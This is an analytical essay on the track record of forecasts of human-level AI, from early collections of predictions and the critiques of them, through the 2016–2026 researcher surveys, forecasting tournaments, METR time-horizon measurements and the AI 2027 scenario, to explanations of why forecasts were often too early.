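AGI researchers and futurists expected AI soon, other AI researchers expected it about two decades later, and people outside these fields expected it much later still. But each group contains very few predictions. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% in the row for "others" would be a single prediction. The date of 2101 is based on only six predictions.

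Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still clearly preferred dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This is convincing for AGI researchers and futurists, but less so for other AI researchers. Probably 6 of their 22 predictions fell in that range, compared with the three or four expected if the predictions within 75 years had been spread evenly and the share beyond 75 years had stayed the same.

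The table also doesn't show which group to believe. AGI researchers may know more about their subject than anyone else, but people who think human-level AI is close have more reason to work on it, so a field can fill up with optimists even if nobody in it reasons badly. AI Impacts guesses in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that this kind of selection makes a group's median prediction about two decades earlier, which is roughly the gap between the two kinds of researcher.

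### Why failed predictions are mostly short ones

Armstrong and Sotala's other argument against recent predictions was that they resembled predictions that had failed. By 2012 the dates of 15 predictions on the list had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala graphed the number of years between when each of these 15 was made and its date for human-level AI, and the graph was much like the one for all the predictions. They inferred that recent predictors were probably making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

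AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this comparison is misleading, because predictions with short horizons come due first. A made-up example makes the problem visible. Suppose that 30 people predict AI in each of four years, and that people's habits never change, so that each time ten of them say 10 years, ten say 20 and ten say 30. At the end of 2012, AI has not arrived:

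| Year of prediction | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 failed |
| 1992 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 still open |
| 2002 | 10 failed | 10 still open | 10 still open |
| 2012 | 10 still open | 10 still open | 10 still open |
| **Failed predictions** | 30 (50%) | 20 (33%) | 10 (17%) |
| **All predictions** | 40 (33%) | 40 (33%) | 40 (33%) |

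Half of the failed predictions looked only 10 years ahead, compared with a third of all predictions. A historian who saw only the failures would think people used to be more optimistic, although the way people made predictions had not changed.

Suppose instead that the historian finds the same proportions among failed predictions as among all predictions. In this example, that could happen only if people in 2012 made a different mix of predictions from everyone before them. They might, for instance, make 60 predictions of 10 years, 30 of 20 years and none of 30 years. The totals would then be 90, 60 and 30, the same proportions as among the failures. An exact match would therefore be a sign that predictions had changed, although Armstrong and Sotala took the resemblance they found as a sign that nothing had.

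In the database, the typical horizon and the typical gap between predictions were both around twenty years. The distortion would be small if the gaps were much longer than the horizons. If a century separated two sets of predictions, for example, all the dates predicted in the first set would have passed before the second set was made.

The resemblance may not have been exact. Armstrong judged it by eye, and said that a formal statistical test on so little data would give only a false sense of certainty. He also noted that the failures included no very long predictions. With 15 cases, the graphs can't show whether people's habits changed.

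### The cleaned set of 65

A sounder method is to compare all the older predictions with all the newer ones, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts did this after cutting the list from 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results, entries that weren't about human-level AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few that were missing from the list.

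Some of the deleted entries had come from recording only one side of a question, as AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes. One group of people had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The list recorded each "within 70 years" answer as a prediction of AI in 70 years and omitted the other answers. It also included Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitchell Kapor but not Kapor's.

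In the cleaned set, people who made predictions before 2000 expected AI to be about as many years away as people who made them later. However many years ahead one looks, the shares of the two groups that expected AI by then differ by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily arise by chance. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they provide little evidence of how expectations changed over the whole period since 1950.

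All six predictions from before 1980 expected AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would fall below it only 1.6% of the time. The founders' published predictions were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones, though Michie's survey suggests that their colleagues were not.

A steady horizon suggests, but doesn't prove, that predictors ignored developments in the field. Someone who gave AI the same small chance of arriving each year would also keep the same horizon, and could be reasonable.

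AI Impacts also compared the public statements with seven surveys of similar people. Three surveys gave medians 7, 11 and 23 years later than the matching statements, one gave a median two years earlier, and three gave medians within the range of the matching statements. AI Impacts puts the difference at roughly a decade. The comparison is rough, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because some of the groups matched poorly and one series of interviews counted as both a survey and a set of statements.

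Still, surveys should probably give later dates than published predictions do, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. Even a careful collector can miss the others. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will describe it, but the rest will probably leave it out, so the collector will have no prediction of theirs to record.

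### Where the 65 predictions came from

Muehlhauser went through the cleaned set and found that about 70% of it came from three groups:

- 5 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971.
- 18 came from a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, largely on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4.
- 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

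That leaves 19 others. (Muehlhauser's page gives 29, which would bring the total to 75.)

The 18 futurists had been discussing the subject among themselves for years, so their dates are not 18 independent opinions. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But they all answered much the same questions within about a year of each other, so their answers resemble a small survey more than a history of opinion.

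The list's compilers also had ties to the people on it. MIRI had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been active on Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser thinks that searchers who knew the machine learning community better might have found quite different predictions. He came across several more himself while reading about AI's history. He also warns that the compilers often worked without the original sources, and he found that later accounts did not always match those sources. The entry under Darrach's name is an example of this risk, since Minsky denied making the prediction that made Darrach's article famous.

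So the list cannot support precise claims about what "experts" believed in a given decade, or whether they predicted better than other people. It is also of little use for judging accuracy, because half of the dates Armstrong extracted from the original list are 2030 or later, and the predictions that have come due all concern the same event.

The wide disagreement is more informative, because it doesn't depend on who counted as an expert or on small differences between graphs. If one person predicts AI in 2030 and another in 2080, at least one of them will be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever it arrives. Different definitions account for some of this disagreement. Nilsson was asked about machines roughly as good as humans, and chose to predict when they could do about 80% of human jobs. The AI researcher Pei Wang's prediction was about machines that process information on roughly the same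 principles as people, whatever they could do. But different definitions are unlikely to explain gaps of half a century between people who were mostly discussing human-level AI.

AI Impacts judged in 2015 that predictions of AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative when combined. Armstrong and Sotala concluded more simply that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. That conclusion holds despite the mistake about experts, because the disagreement and the lack of feedback are enough to support it. But, as one reader of Armstrong's first report objected, being less certain means allowing for earlier dates as well as later ones. Someone who expects AI later than the forecasters do only because past forecasters were wrong is also relying on an untested judgment.

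## Surveys, tournaments and company forecasts scored, 2016–2026

Since 2016 several organizations have asked large groups of people the same questions about AI, recorded the answers and later checked some of them. This avoids many of the faults in the collections of old predictions. The organizers chose the questions before anyone knew the outcomes, and they kept the cautious answers along with the bold ones. Many questions were about the next few years, so forecasters could soon find out how they had done. At first they overestimated and underestimated progress about equally, but by 2026 most had underestimated it.

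### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who found the mistake about experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, also leads the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, and compare them with a survey from 2016. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each event:

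| Survey | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Full automation of labor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three dates with three probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, so that year is not the middle respondent's date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment.

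The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers apparently revised their near-term expectations much less. For the 32 narrower tasks in both of the later surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average.

The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than a year of news did. The half of respondents who named a year for each probability put HLMI 17 years away, while the half who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The move in 2023 was still real, because even 34 years was less than the previous survey's combined figure of 37.

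Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents put full automation of labor about seventy years later than HLMI. Before asking about full automation, the researchers asked about truck drivers, surgeons and two other occupations, and told respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded respondents of obstacles. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems big enough to justify a seventy-year gap, so respondents probably had no settled view of when either event would happen.

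### How the milestones of 2016 turned out

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a hit song. Levermore checked which of them machines could do by February 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He estimated that the researchers had expected machines to manage about 9 by then, and judged that they had managed 10, though he thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. The researchers' Brier score was 0.19, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

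Levermore tested whether the researchers had been too hopeful or too cautious by changing all their forecast dates. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon, their score would have been about 0.26 or 0.27. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was 0.31. The researchers therefore had the overall speed about right and some idea of which tasks would come first.

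Ten tasks out of 32 is 31%, and a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.21, only slightly worse than the researchers' 0.19. Nobody could have known that rate in 2016, so the researchers deserve credit for coming close to it, but their knowledge of individual tasks added little. Levermore's method may also have worsened their score, because he rounded most of their probabilities down.

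He noticed that progress had been faster than expected in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later, and after that writing and coding mattered far more to most forecasts than robotics did.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 172 questions and 169 participants. Some participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on world events. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether skilled short-term forecasters tended toward any particular view of long-term risks.

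Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI. Three of these asked how well language models would do on sets of test questions: MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

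| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast that gave the gold medal a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. A forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. All four failures came from underestimating language models, so they are not independent.

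The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this is not good evidence that they understood it better. They did worse on green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts were more optimistic about the technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

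Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The comparison covers every subject, so it doesn't prove that a trend line would have predicted the gold medal.

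The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, so a good record on short-term questions doesn't show whom to trust on long-term ones. A question due in 2030 may be more relevant. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

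Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited the public to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people did. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so a skeptic might have expected them to be carried away. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that helped analyze the results, their median forecasts for five tests of AI were mostly close:

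| Test | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

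The forecasters were too optimistic about one test, too pessimistic about two, and almost exactly right about the others. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted faster gains than the rest but were no more accurate.

Respondents badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from that higher start. The old starting figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, which few people had imagined.

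Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for hacking, 65% for acting without supervision, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. But forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

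### Time horizons at 50% and at 80%

Many recent forecasts concern time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them. METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and calculates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon, at which it should succeed four times in five, is several times shorter, so comparing a forecast of one with a measurement of the other gives an error of that size. In early 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but on April 20 the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours.

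The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought it might reach eight hours by that summer. When it didn't, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was only somewhat faster than before. He estimated that horizons had historically doubled every 210 days and were doubling about every 135 days in 2025. He later expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which was shorter than Greenblatt had expected.

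Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report estimated the cost of training human-level AI, forecast in January 2026, when the 50% horizon was about five hours, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative. She warned that METR was running out of tasks long enough to test such models, so the true figure could be from 5 to 66 hours.

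It is hard to say whether she was right the first time. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her 24, but they used new, harder tasks. If 12 hours was correct in February and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the old tasks would have given about 70 hours by then. The 12-hour estimate may also have been too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that the estimate falls by 40% without the tasks METR has made public, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few of them.

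Errors in estimating how long tasks take people also distort the two horizons differently. If METR records some hard tasks as short and some easy ones as long, models will fail a few "short" tasks and complete a few "long" ones, so their success rate will appear to fall more gradually with task length than it does. This makes the 80% horizon too short and, for the best models, the 50% horizon too long, so METR should perhaps reduce the latter by 30%.

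The clearest test of forecasts about the 80% horizon comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 to question experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, models had made nearly all the progress that the experts expected to take eight months.

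The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or about five months at the rate METR reported in November.

The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercial system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' often-quoted median of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave only an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20%, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance is closer to 2057.

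### Dates that came too early

While the surveys underestimated the pace of AI progress, several famous people overestimated it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative news site Townhall, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake.

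Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than people, which has come true for some kinds of scan, and that radiologists would then have nothing to do. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures, and a radiologist who reads scans faster can read more of them. In 1960, Herbert Simon had separated what machines could do from which jobs people would keep, and Hinton's forecast would have been better if he had done the same.

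In 2020 Elon Musk wrongly predicted in an interview with *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong who collects and grades predictions each year, lists his later forecasts. In 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would come "next year for sure". jessicata marked the forecast for 2025 "mostly false", but added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. His forecast for 2026 has less than a month to run. AI now proves theorems that specialists could not, but to meet the forecast it would also have to surpass every human at tasks such as wiring a house.

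Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". In September, when the forecast came due, jessicata judged it false "in the relevant sense". Readers disagreed about which sense was relevant. One thought Amodei must have meant lines of code, a natural measure of the amount of code but a poor measure of work. Another linked to an analysis that found the claim false by that measure even inside Anthropic. By the end of 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei's forecast was only months too early. Anthropic's larger forecast, which is about to come due, expected "powerful AI", as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, in late 2026 or early 2027.

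AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had judged five predictions by September 2026. It marked four as missed, including those of Hinton, Musk and Amodei, and counted only the olympiad gold medal as a success. The site covers the "loudest" predictions, and people who expect little to happen seldom make loud ones. jessicata, who found that most of a list of predictions for 2025 had overestimated AI, noted the same bias in that list. These collections are therefore good evidence that particular people predicted advances too early, but poor evidence about forecasters in general.

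### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future. In it, an imaginary company automates its own programming in March 2027 and has superhuman AI by the end of the year. The writers, led by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, included many numbers so that people could check the predictions.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own forecasts by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in its scenario for each quantitative prediction. If something took three months in the scenario and six in reality, its pace was 50%. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified, for example, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20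 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the numbers are averaged. The writers averaged by category because seven of the 15 numbers were about computing power. A plain average gives 75%. The published graph of time horizons also contained an error. Horizons were growing at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the writers' model had implied. By August 2026, according to their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Self-grading deserves some suspicion, but the writers published the underlying numbers, which few other forecasters have done.

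The story was never the same as the writers' median forecasts, which were later and have moved a good deal. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had worked with them, describes how their dates became later during 2025 as progress disappointed them. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) they moved them back, because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought and coding programs had become much more useful. These are their medians for an "automated coder", a system so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code:

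| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Forecasters who use evidence well should move their dates both earlier and later, as these two did. But Kokotajlo's date moved by about two years in seven months, so the evidence had not narrowed it down much to begin with. The FutureSearch forecaster saw many events from the story come true, including a model that became an expert hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and moved only from 2032 to 2031.

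The biggest change came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This milestone, which is harder than the automated coder, is reached when a company would choose AI researchers working alone over the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

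Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the story did not reach until five months later. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance.

Outsiders cannot properly check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is near 1.3, AI was speeding up progress by only about a quarter, and there was much less reason to change the forecast. The new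 date is better supported than most past predictions, but it still depends heavily on one uncertain estimate.

### Todd's review

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd thought someone would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18. That fits Amodei's forecast about code, but not Musk's.

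Todd also scored his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

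He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also added where he should have multiplied. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same progress later takes it from 10% to 20%, whereas adding the same two points gives only 12%.

Todd's review has the same kind of bias that Lehmann found on Metaculus, because he scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October. A forecast that is too low can be shown wrong early, but one that is too high cannot be until December 31. His own guess that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by then may turn out too high. The bias cannot explain the FrontierMath result, which was already almost three times his forecast with three months left.

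Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. The forecasts that were too low were mostly about what models can do and how much money their makers earn.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics produced the largest errors. Surveys usually asked when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In the preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, or by about 2050. For theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, the figure was 22 years. A new survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 put the date for a Millennium-level problem at about 2054, according to Todd, so researchers had if anything become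 more doubtful.

The LEAP panel was less pessimistic. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that experts gave a 20% chance for a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. Todd's own forecast was 7% by the end of 2027.

In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The Unique Games Conjecture followed in October. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count that the LessWrong writer djbinder published in early December, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100,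 32 had been solved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

A fast computer might find counterexamples by trying many cases, so djbinder checked how many of the AI results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples. A fifth were, compared with a quarter of what people had found in the previous decade.

A few people had expected something like this. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt's date was too early by a couple of months at most. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. jessicata correctly marked this false, but McLau was wrong by nine months, while the researchers surveyed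 that December were wrong by about 28 years. If each forecast were scored when it came due, McLau would have ranked last for most of 2026.

Todd says he was wrong because he expected a wide gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Many people reasonably expected this too. Lovelace's objection rests on much the same distinction.

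The proofs also changed some forecasts of human-level AI. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, on November 13, Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

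Mathematics may be a poor guide to other fields. A computer can check a proof in minutes, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work. An experiment in AI research can take weeks on expensive machines, and in law or management nobody may agree on whether an answer was right. But people said similar things about the gap between olympiad problems and research mathematics, which closed in a little over a year.

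Ege Erdil, a researcher long known for expecting slow progress, remained less convinced. In 2025 Erdil gave about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. In a debate that Patel hosted on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil was one of the more cautious participants, but this median was still 76 years earlier than the date AI researchers gave in 2023 for the full automation of labor.

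## Why AI has been expected soon for generations

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress in the years before late 2026, but for decades the best-known predictions of human-level AI were too early. The usual jokes exaggerate this pattern. Only about a third of collected predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, and tests did not support the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Still, prominent people kept expecting AI soon, and others have blamed this on poor judgment, missing ideas, self-interest and shifting definitions.

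### Judgment without practice

Armstrong and Sotala drew on research by the psychologists James Shanteau (1992) and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) on when experts judge well. Experts tend to do well on tasks that repeat, can be broken into parts, and give quick feedback. They do badly on one-off problems in changing conditions, especially when they cannot check their answers. Predicting human-level AI has most of the features of the second group. The only feature Armstrong and Sotala found that clearly favors good judgment is that people expect some errors.

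Forecasters can improve their predictions by splitting up the problem, making interim predictions or building an explicit model, since a simple formula that uses an expert's own criteria often beats the expert. But a surprising number of the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection did none of this. Armstrong and Sotala list I. J. Good's 1962 forecast, and one Armstrong himself made in 2007, as examples of dates based only on the predictor's feelings.

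Feedback has since become more common. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes 111 questions about AI that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had answers. But Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who predicts next year's test scores well may still be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

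The lack of feedback explains why bad forecasts went uncorrected and why forecasters disagreed so widely, but not why the famous forecasts were too early. Without feedback, forecasters could just as easily have guessed too late.

### Effort and insight

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" helps to explain early dates. Grind is work that needs only time, money and effort, and people predict fairly well when it will be finished. Video games, for example, often come out late but seldom absurdly late, even though making them takes a good deal of creativity. Insight means a new and unexpected idea, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when such an idea will solve a major problem. If AI needs insights, it is even harder to date than the proof of a conjecture, because the conjecture is at least a clear question, while nobody can say what insights AI needs.

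A forecaster can only count the steps they know about. Suppose someone correctly estimates that a machine will take ten years to engineer, but overlooks a discovery that must come first. If the discovery has a 5% chance of being made each year, the median wait for it is about 14 years, so the median total is about 24 years instead of ten. Overlooking a necessary step makes the predicted date too early. The delay is shorter if any one of three such discoveries would be enough, because the median wait for the first is then less than five years.

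The founders of AI expected to find a quick way around the combinatorial explosion and fell for the first-step fallacy. Predictions based on computing power can have the same weakness. Armstrong and Sotala point out that "Moore's law hence AI" is a pure grind argument, which works only if AI needs no new insights, and that many people who make it never show that none are needed.

Insight can also come sooner than expected. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. AI proved it 14 years later, decades before most surveyed researchers had expected AI to solve anything so hard. If a prediction depends on ideas nobody has had yet, that is a reason to give a wide range of dates, including some early ones.

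### Who speaks and who gets quoted

Optimists are more likely to go into AI. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, this distorts the public record because some groups make more predictions than others. Of 41 public statements since 2000 in the group's edited collection, 13 came from researchers working on human-level AI, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from anyone else. Researchers working on human-level AI tend to give earlier dates than their colleagues, and they made almost a third of the statements despite being a small part of the field.

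AI Impacts also suggests why people who expect AI soon write about it more. A danger ten years away worries people more than one a century away, and publishers probably prefer the more worrying book. People also tend to say what they think others don't believe. "Homeopathy works" gets more Google results than "homeopathy doesn't work", though this probably doesn't reflect what most people think. This habit should favor unusually late predictions as well as unusually early ones.

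Surveys avoid much of this bias, because people who have nothing striking to say answer them too. Grace and colleagues also checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely than others to answer their survey. But a survey of AI researchers can't include the people who stayed out of the field because they thought it hopeless.

The idea that everyone in the early field expected AI soon comes largely from whose predictions people wrote down and later quoted. The best evidence for this is Donald Michie's 1972 survey. Its median predicted wait for AI was the third longest of the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared, though its answer options were coarse. Meanwhile, the field's founders were publishing much earlier dates.

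### Money and competition

A more cynical explanation, which does not fit the founders, is that a date about twenty years away suits predictors because it is near enough to make their work seem important and too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers. Herbert Simon was 41 when he gave computers ten years to win the world chess championship, so he could expect to be around when the ten years were up. Predictors would also be safer saying fifty years than twenty.

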